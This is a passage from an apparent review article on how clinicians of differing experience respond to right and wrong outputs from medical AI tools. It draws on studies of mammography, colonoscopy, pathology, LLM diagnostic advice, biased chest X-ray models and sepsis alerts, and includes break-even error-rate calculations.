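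Students said the model's diagnosis had changed their mind in 32.7% of answers, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. But students' accuracy rose slightly less than radiographers' when the model was right (13.0 points compared with 14.7) and fell more when it was wrong (9.6 points compared with 4.3).

This fits the idea that experience helps people choose which outputs to follow, but the study is weak evidence for it. The results for wrong outputs come from only 53 student answers and 39 radiographer answers. Before seeing any AI output, students were right about 50% of the time and radiographers about 57%. Both rates are close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Viewing conditions may be one reason for the low accuracy, since 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a phone and 3% on a diagnostic workstation.

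The most dramatic result comes from the study with the fewest decisions. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that marks sentences in a child's record that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the suggestion was correct, trainees were right 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%.

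The reversal was statistically significant, but the 0% means none of four decisions and the 67% means four of six. Percentages based on so few decisions are unstable. For a child the study calls River, trained clinicians were right in two of four decisions with the software's wrong suggestion and in neither of two decisions without it, which is not good evidence that the wrong suggestion helped them.

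In all five studies, the less experienced group did worse when the AI was wrong. That consistency is some evidence of a real pattern, because the studies differed in task, country and type of error. The size of the difference is much less certain, and the AI's errors affected every group.

### Whether experience predicts who benefits

A hospital deciding who should get a tool needs to know its overall effect on each clinician when right and wrong outputs occur in their usual proportions. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect for the largest group of radiologists in this literature. It is one of the nine studies that Jackson and colleagues count as finding similar benefit. The 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, from fluid around the lungs to broken ribs.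 Most read 30 patients' X-rays with AI predictions and 30 other patients' X-rays without them. Error was the distance between a radiologist's probability and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

AI reduced error by about 0.5 points on average among the half of radiologists who benefited most and increased it by about 0.4 in the other half. Yu and colleagues tried to predict which half a radiologist would be in from whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialized in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics was useful, alone or together. Radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09.

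Radiologists' unaided skill did not predict how much they benefited from the AI either. This is surprising because weaker radiologists have more errors to correct, and a less careful analysis of the same data would have wrongly shown that they gained more.

Regression to the mean can make AI appear to help weaker readers more than stronger ones. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each read 30 cases alone, and by luck one gets 18 right and the other 24. When they read the same cases with AI, both get 22. The first seems to have gained four cases and the second to have lost two, but they differed only in their luck when reading alone. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of benefit. With separate cases,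 the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

A hospital that tests its own staff can make the same mistake if it ranks clinicians by their unaided scores and then compares how much each one improved on the same cases. The lowest scorers will seem to benefit most even if the tool does nothing. Grouping clinicians by years in practice avoids this problem because luck on the test doesn't affect how long someone has worked.

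Küper and colleagues also found that experience made no difference to the total effect. With AI, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among dermatologists with up to five years in the specialty, and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more than five. The groups were almost equally accurate without AI, so years in practice predicted skill at this task poorly.

These results are consistent with the studies of wrong outputs. In the chest X-ray study, when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' errors by about 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased them by nearly 17. But 176,130 readings fell in the first category and only 371 in the second. The very large AI errors changed the overall average by less than 0.04 points, so even if they misled one group of radiologists twice as much as another, the groups' overall results would look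 almost the same. Yu and colleagues did not report whether bad predictions hurt newer radiologists more. Their study is strong evidence against using experience to decide who should get this tool, but it provides little evidence about who needs protection from its worst errors.

The chest X-ray tool may also be a poor test of which clinicians can benefit from AI, because its average effect on the error was close to zero. It showed probabilities without marking where the problem was on the X-ray, which may have made the predictions hard for anyone to use.

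### Colonoscopy results from real patients

Colonoscopy is the main area in which researchers have compared newer and experienced clinicians as they treat real patients. The software draws a box around a possible polyp on the live video. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 795 patients at four Danish centers. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* was also a randomized trial. *Usefulness of AI-Equipped Endoscopy for Detecting Colorectal Adenoma during Colonoscopy Screening* followed 100 patients in Japan. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, Ham, Lee and colleagues (2025)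 compared patients at a Korean hospital where nurses had sent them to rooms with or without AI during routine work.

| Study | Endoscopists | Detection rate without AI | With AI | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagström and colleagues | More than 1,000 colonoscopies | 47.3% | 59.9% | Yes |
| *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* | Experienced | 43% | 44% | No |
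| | Less experienced | 27% | 42% | No |
| *Usefulness of AI-Equipped Endoscopy for Detecting Colorectal Adenoma during Colonoscopy Screening* | Non-experts | 56.6% | 69.5% | Yes |
| Ham and colleagues | Trainees | 27.2% | 51.5% | Yes |
| | Experienced, high unaided and aided detection | 39.2% | 45.8% | No |
| | Experienced, low unaided and aided detection | 19.3% | 20.0% | No |

Three of the four studies suggest that less experienced endoscopists gain more. In the Danish trial, experts and non-experts probably improved by similar amounts, although the improvement was significant only for experts. Detection rose by 12.5 points among all patients and by 12.6 among the experts' patients. If experts did a similar share of the procedures with and without AI, the non-experts must have improved by about 12 points as well. Their result probably missed significance because they did fewer procedures.

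The Korean trainees' improvement of 24 points is the largest in the table, but it is based on only 33 colonoscopies with AI. The same study's results for four experienced endoscopists are more informative. All four had done at least 3,000 colonoscopies, yet their detection rates were 19%, 21%, 41% and 46%. The two with the lowest rates hardly improved with AI, although they had the most room to do so. Perhaps they inspected the bowel less thoroughly, which would limit the AI because it can draw a box only around something the camera has passed over. In this study, inspections of six minutes or more were strongly associated with finding adenomas.

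Experienced endoscopists may benefit from AI in ways that the detection rate does not capture. In the Japanese study, the rate for experts did not change significantly, but they found 1.7 adenomas per procedure with AI and 1.45 without it. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, experienced endoscopists found sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 27% of examinations with AI and 11% without it. Less experienced endoscopists found them in 11% of examinations with or without AI. Boxes marking possible lesions on the screen may be more useful to endoscopists who can recognize what they are being shown.

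The size of the benefit in routine care is also uncertain. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covered 17,604 colonoscopies and found detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. This difference is much smaller than in most of the trials.

Colonoscopy studies can't show whether newer or experienced doctors are more easily misled by AI. When the AI draws a box in the wrong place, the doctor usually needs only a second look to see that nothing is there, whereas a wrong category on a mammogram is much harder to check. In the Danish trial, doctors removed harmless tissue in 15.1% of examinations with AI and 17.1% without, so wrong boxes did not lead to more unnecessary removals overall.

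### Why experience could change the response

Clinicians who can't judge a case well on their own have little to check the output against. This should lead them to accept more wrong outputs and reject more correct ones. The eardrum study found this pattern among students and the newest doctors. As with clinician A in the earlier example, changing how much they trust AI would fix few of these mistakes.

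If newer clinicians simply trusted AI more, they would accept more of its outputs, right or wrong, so they would over-rely more but under-rely less. The dermatologists fit this explanation better. Küper and colleagues found that those with more experience trusted the AI less, and that lower trust went with rejecting more of its outputs, both wrong and right. But the effect was tiny. Each extra year of experience reduced the weight of advice by about 0.001 through lower trust, so 20 years would reduce it by about 0.02 on a scale where 1 means adopting the output completely.

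**Lower confidence.** Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. Newer clinicians are often less sure. In the autism study, trainees rated their confidence at 0.70 without the software and 1.15 with it, on a scale where 1 means "confident" and 2 means "very confident". Trained clinicians barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.50. The trainees' confidence rose although their accuracy did not, which could make them less likely to ask a colleague for help. (With so few participants, the difference between the two groups' changes was not significant.)

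Low confidence can lead a clinician to use AI well, as when a resident who is unsure about a mammogram looks again because the AI has marked something. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, their reasons were fairly evenly divided between having overlooked a finding, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A study that records only the final category would miss these changes in confidence.

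Clinicians who are less accurate on their own have more room to improve with AI. One who is right in 60% of cases alone can gain up to 40 percentage points, while one who is right in 95% can gain only 5. This can make a tool more useful to newer clinicians even if they use it less well. However, the room to improve depends on skill at the task rather than years of experience, and it is only an upper limit on the gain. The Korean endoscopists with low detection rates, for example, had plenty of room to improve but did not.

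Jackson and colleagues argue that experts' lower trust may be appropriate for them as a group, since they have less to gain from the tool and more to lose. The argument depends on experience being a good proxy for skill. Where it isn't, as among the dermatologists, lower trust brings no advantage on average, and an experienced clinician who is weak at a particular task may reject the advice they most need. Jackson and colleagues also accept that individual clinicians often can't tell which outputs to trust, even when their group's average level of trust is about right.

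### The break-even error rate

Being misled more often and benefiting more overall are compatible. To see when both happen, take a group's average gain in accuracy on cases where the output is right, and its average loss on cases where the output is wrong. With e as the tool's error rate, the earlier formula for net gain shortens to:

Net gain = (1 − e) × gain − e × loss

Net gain is zero when:

e = gain ÷ (gain + loss)

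This is the break-even error rate, below which the group is more accurate with the tool than without it.

In an invented example, novices working alone are right in 60% of cases. Correct AI output raises this to 90%, a gain of 30 points, and wrong output lowers it to 20%, a loss of 40. These gains and losses cancel out when the AI is wrong in 43% of cases (30 ÷ 70). Experts working alone are right in 90% of cases. Correct output raises this to 95%, a gain of 5 points, and wrong output lowers it to 70%, a loss of 20, so their gains and losses cancel out at an AI error rate of 20% (5 ÷ 25).

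| Tool's error rate | Change in novices' accuracy | Change in experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +23 points | +2.5 points |
| 20% | +16 points | 0 |
| 30% | +9 points | −2.5 points |
| 43% | 0 | −5.75 points |
| 50% | −5 points | −7.5 points |

When the output is wrong, the novices give up 40 of every 60 right answers, an over-reliance rate of 67%. The experts' rate is 22%. Yet the novices benefit more from the tool at every error rate in the table, and when 30% of its outputs are wrong, it helps them but harms the experts. A hospital that looked only at over-reliance might mistakenly take the tool away from the novices.

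The same calculation works for three of the real studies. Their gains and losses are rounded, so the break-even rates are approximate.

| Group | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even error rate | Error rate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (Hedman and colleagues) | 14 points | 18 points | 44% | 14% |
| Physicians, up to 5 years | 17 | 16 | 52% | 14% |
| Physicians, 6–10 years | 16 | 15 | 52% | 14% |
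| Physicians, 11 years or more | 16 | 20 | 44% | 14% |
| Student radiographers (Rainey and colleagues) | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% | 43% |
| Qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 43% |
| Dermatologists, all levels (Küper and colleagues) | 3 | 7 | 30% | 21% |

Every group was below its break-even rate and became more accurate with AI. But none of these studies shows the pattern from the invented example, in which novices can tolerate a much worse tool than experts can. In the eardrum study, the students and the most experienced physicians have the same break-even rate, and in the radiography study, the qualified staff have the higher one. This is probably because the experienced participants were not much better than the others without AI, so they had nearly as much to gain. The invented experts were already right 90% of the time. The pattern should be more common in tasks where experience makes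 clinicians much more skilled.

A break-even rate is only as accurate as the gain and loss used to calculate it, and these can change with how often the errors occur and where. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake caused by a wrong output does twice as much harm as a right output prevents, the loss counts double, and the break-even rate falls from 43% to 27% for the invented novices and from 20% to 11% for the invented experts.

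For alerts, a hospital needs to do the calculation twice, once for patients with an alert and once for patients without one. In the earlier sepsis example with the low threshold, 83% of the alerts were false, but only 1.3% of the patients without an alert had sepsis. If staff gain a great deal from each true alert and lose little from a false one, 83% could still be below the break-even rate for alerts. The break-even rate for patients without an alert would depend instead on how often the missing alert leads staff into errors of omission.

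## When clinicians follow wrong outputs

The mammography studies by Dratsch and Pesapane tested the effect of wrong suggestions. A newer study tested a case they didn't cover, in which the tool leaves a cancer unmarked.

### Missing a finding after a false all-clear

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the NHS breast screening program read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The tool marks any region it scores at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. The researchers chose mammograms on which the tool often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

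Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers found a median of 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers interpret the lower rate as less searching when the AI had not marked the right area. The fixation rate did not change when the AI was right.

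The change in gaze amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which is too small to explain the missed cancers by itself. A reader can miss a cancer by never looking at it, by looking too briefly to recognize it, or by looking at it and judging it harmless. An average over the whole mammogram doesn't separate these possibilities. Some readers may have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the mark was missing.

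RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With AI, they spent longer looking at regions that contained lesions, and they were more accurate overall. The researchers thought that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through normal cases. That reassurance would be harmful when a low score is wrong.

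In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers did better with AI even on the 14 mammograms without cancer that the tool had marked. The share they correctly judged normal rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, although the tool displayed three marks. The marks had scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

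The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which could explain both the fewer cancers found and the fewer false alarms. No group read the mammograms twice without AI, so the missing marks may not explain all of the 32-point drop. The readers also had little experience of working with AI.

Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. Less experienced readers may not do so. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the AI marked a harmless variation, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.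 Experience may protect clinicians better against a false mark, which they can inspect, than against a missing one. More marks also take more time to read, and the median reading time in the mammography study rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### Failing to learn from patients' outcomes

A radiologist may not learn for years that a mammogram contained a cancer. Faster feedback should make a bad tool easier to recognize, but it did not help much in two experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. The 223 physicians who took part had 11 to 13 years of experience on average. Each physician completed the same online task:

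1. The physician reads that an AI has classified patients with a rare disease as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. The disease and the drug are both invented.
2. A patient appears with one of these labels and no other clinical information.
3. The physician decides whether to give the drug.
4. The screen immediately shows whether the patient recovered.
5. After 60 patients, 30 with each label, the physician rates the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

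The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| Result | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
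| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the AI's labels look right to anyone who counted recoveries by label. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, but only because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician would have to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. In the second experiment, she would have to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

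A single physician's results were also noisy. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates would differ by chance by 14 points or more about a third of the time. But chance differences would favor each label equally often, so they can't explain why physicians on average rated the drug about 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group.

The ratings themselves are harder to interpret. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. A physician who saw 70% of treated patients recover and answered "70" would be ignoring natural recovery, which is a serious mistake but not necessarily a sign of trust in AI. The difference in ratings between the two labels is better evidence of the AI's influence.

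It's also debatable whether the physicians were wrong to follow the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels could be reasonable, since physicians normally work within established protocols. Members of the public had behaved the same way in the group's earlier experiments, which didn't explicitly say the labels came from AI. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability predicted how strongly they followed the labels. The effect may therefore come from authoritative labels in general, rather than from AI labels specifically.

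On a ward, physicians have much more information about each patient, but they see outcomes later, and those outcomes have many other causes. So a hospital shouldn't assume that staff will notice a bad model from how their patients do.

### Following fluent written advice

A language model gives reasons as well as an answer, and confident prose could make a wrong answer more convincing. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

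Half of the physicians were offered the original recommendations. The other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results:

| Measure | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
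| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors reduced correct first-choice diagnoses by about 37 points in the three cases that contained them.

No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. Suppose physicians working alone would have chosen the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases. Correct advice would then account for about 10 points of the gap between the groups, and wrong advice for about 4. The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse decisions than correct advice, even among trained physicians who can choose whether to look at it. It doesn't measure how often physicians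 over-relied on ChatGPT, and it can't show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group.

The trial also did not test whether fluency was responsible, because both groups read the same sort of prose. Sánchez notes that the studies in his review had not tested this concern directly. Evidence on written explanations is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred particularly strongly to a language model when they saw its explanation before making their own judgment. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the model's mistakes.

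GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

### Working under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. They worked alone first and repeated the task with a real AI model at least two weeks later. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

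The estimate matters because direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumor cells. Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if an expert's estimate was on the correct side of this threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side when the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 readings, or 7%. The count was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown.

These mistakes were larger on average under time pressure, but the difference could easily be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely within each group. The final estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 28 points in the 19 cases with one.

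The evidence is stronger that pressure made experts rely more on the AI in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically significant difference. This measure includes both right and wrong outputs, so the added reliance may have helped experts when the AI's estimates were good and hurt them when the estimates were bad.

The study also shows that a tool can improve average accuracy without improving decisions. AI reduced the average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold, they moved to the wrong side 38 times and to the right side 29 times. A laboratory that used the estimates to decide which samples to sequence would have made slightly more wrong decisions because of these changes.

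Experts gave less weight to poor outputs. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first answer and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference would appear even if the experts never saw the AI's estimate, because an expert's second estimate will often be closer to the truth, and therefore closer to a good AI estimate.

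A countdown on one image also imperfectly reproduces the time pressure of a busy day. Pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, and they can spend longer on a difficult one. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments outside medicine in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it.

### Using a model that is biased against certain patients

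A model can make the same mistake for every patient in a group if it learns from its training data that age or sex predicts a disease. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants would notice such mistakes. Malcom and Smith describe the study in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

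Each participant used a written case and a chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They judged some cases without a model, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations and 231 did not.

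| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of these, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. Some heatmaps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low-density bones in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician had to understand what the heatmap represented and why the highlighted area was suspicious. Two-thirds of participants didn't know that patients' demographics could bias AI.

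This experiment is now old and tested an older kind of model, and it does not show that every explanation fails. But its results illustrate how overall accuracy can hide harm from systematic errors. Suppose a model behaves like the biased one for patients over 80, who make up 15% of a hospital's cases, and like the standard one for everyone else. Without heatmaps, clinicians' overall accuracy would rise by about 0.8 percentage points, while their accuracy for patients over 80 would fall by 11.3 percentage points. The hospital would have to check results for that group separately to find the problem.

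### Why the reported rates differ

Three other studies widen the range of results. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 46 of 1,300 readings, but corrected 384 errors. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less on average than the right ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the AI showed them a wrong main suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time.

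| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-ear images | 3.5% | Right answers changed to wrong ones, out of all readings |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | Right answers changed to match wrong outputs, out of all readings |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 11 points | Fall in accuracy with a biased model compared with no AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | 18 points | Difference between error-free advice and advice with errors in half of the cases |
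| Taib and colleagues | 32 points | Fall in sensitivity on cancers the AI missed |
| Nurse-dominant pilot | 50% | Wrong recommendations accepted |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 56% | First diagnoses that matched a wrong suggestion on the screen |

Much of the range in reported rates comes from researchers using different denominators. In the ear study, clinicians made 46 harmful changes, or 3.5% of all readings. Only 13 of these happened when the AI disagreed with the clinician's first answer, which is 1% of all readings. But clinicians had few chances to over-rely, since they rejected the AI's answer and ended up right only 33 times. Adding these 33 cases to the 13 gives about 46 in which the clinician was right alone and the AI was wrong, and clinicians gave up the right answer in 28% of them.

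The pathologists' 7% would rise in the same way. If the AI put five of the 20 images on the wrong side of the threshold, and experts working alone got three-quarters of those readings right, there would have been 105 chances to over-rely. The 38 cases of over-reliance would then give a rate of 36%. The real number of chances may differ, but 7% is not the probability that a pathologist follows a wrong output.

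The highest figures can overstate how often AI leads clinicians into error, because clinicians and AI can make the same mistake independently. In the Spanish study, the AI also generated suggestions during some consultations without showing them to the physicians. When a hidden suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis still matched it 39% of the time. The match rate was about 17 points higher when the suggestion was displayed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool helped overall, as physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with AI (75% against 62%). The nurses' 50% may likewise include recommendations they would have chosen anyway.

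Even with the same formula, the rates would differ because errors vary in how plausible they are and how easily clinicians can check them. Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice often reduced performance in the 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice. But in studies that compared agreement, clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice.

### From laboratory rates to patient harm

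Experiments can show that a type of wrong output misleads clinicians, but the number of patients affected depends on how often that output occurs. In a hypothetical screening program, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the AI tool misses six of them. A reader like the typical one in the eye-tracking study would find about four of those six without AI and about two with it, so using AI would add two missed cancers per 10,000 women before any second reading. The overall gain in the Swedish screening trial is net of any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the AI.

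Clinicians could be more or less likely to follow a given wrong output in practice than in an experiment. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a tool working well may miss a change in its performance after a software update. On the other hand, clinicians on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague.

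Clinicians may also be more skeptical of AI than of one another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers responded when the first opinion came from AI or from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, so final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

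There is little direct evidence of patients being harmed because clinicians followed a wrong output. The clearest field data come from automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), a much older technology than today's AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that the computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients in 10% of cases received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

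ECGs are unusually suitable for this kind of study because the trace stays on file and a specialist can reread it. After a missed sepsis alert, by contrast, the record may show that treatment was late but not whether the nurse would have acted sooner without the tool.

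## When clinicians ignore outputs

A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert may be making a mistake or saving time for a patient who needs her more. Clinicians under-rely on decision support when they ignore a correct output and get the case wrong as a result, which is harmful. Ignoring an output is justified when it is wrong, or when it is right but the team is already treating the problem. A count of dismissed alerts doesn't distinguish between these cases. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite studies in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of pop-up alerts, which could reflect dangerous neglect or a reasonable response to bad alerts.

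### Alert arithmetic

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis. The hospital's model flags 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Staff receive 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% of the alerts are right. If staff are already treating half of the 16 patients, only 8 of the 114 alerts are useful.

| Patient | Alerts | Effect of ignoring the alert |
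|---|---|---|
| No sepsis | 98 | Saves time and may avoid unnecessary antibiotics |
| Sepsis, already being treated | 8 | Usually none |
| Sepsis, not yet recognized | 8 | May delay treatment |

A nurse who dismissed only the 106 alerts in the first two rows would dismiss 93% of all alerts and make no mistakes. If she dismissed 106 alerts at random, she would have the same dismissal rate but miss about seven of the eight useful alerts.

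If checking an alert takes five minutes, the staff spend nine and a half hours on all 114, or about 71 minutes for each useful one. A hospital might accept that much work for sepsis but not for a minor drug interaction. In practice, staff rarely spend five minutes. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where pop-ups fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is an average of less than five seconds per alert, too short to check on a patient.

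Alert fatigue is the habit of paying less attention to alerts after seeing many useless ones. The habit can easily form when dismissing an alert is the right choice 93% of the time. In this example, turning off alerts for patients already in treatment would barely help, raising the share of useful alerts from 7% to 7.5% (8 of the remaining 106). Raising the specificity to 98% would help much more, leaving about 20 false alerts and making 22% of all alerts useful.

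### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model became the standard example of a tool that staff had good reason to ignore. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*. The outside test mentioned earlier, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, found only 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It also reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and they were probably right to ignore many of the others.

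*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compares the two versions more fairly than the separate tests described earlier. Both ran on the same 227,091 hospital stays, with the old version scoring silently in the background. Each version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure, range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
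|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. If each alert is counted separately, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not solve the accuracy problem.

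The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were still running the old version.

### Late, redundant and inconvenient alerts

An accurate alert doesn't help if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of the early Epic model in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 once researchers excluded predictions made after treatment planning had begun, so its predictions had partly reflected what clinicians already suspected. The updated version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

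Warning time varied widely between sites. At the University of Michigan, correct alerts came a median of 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, compared with 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare. At Oregon Health & Science University, about a quarter of correct alerts came essentially no earlier than the clinicians acted.

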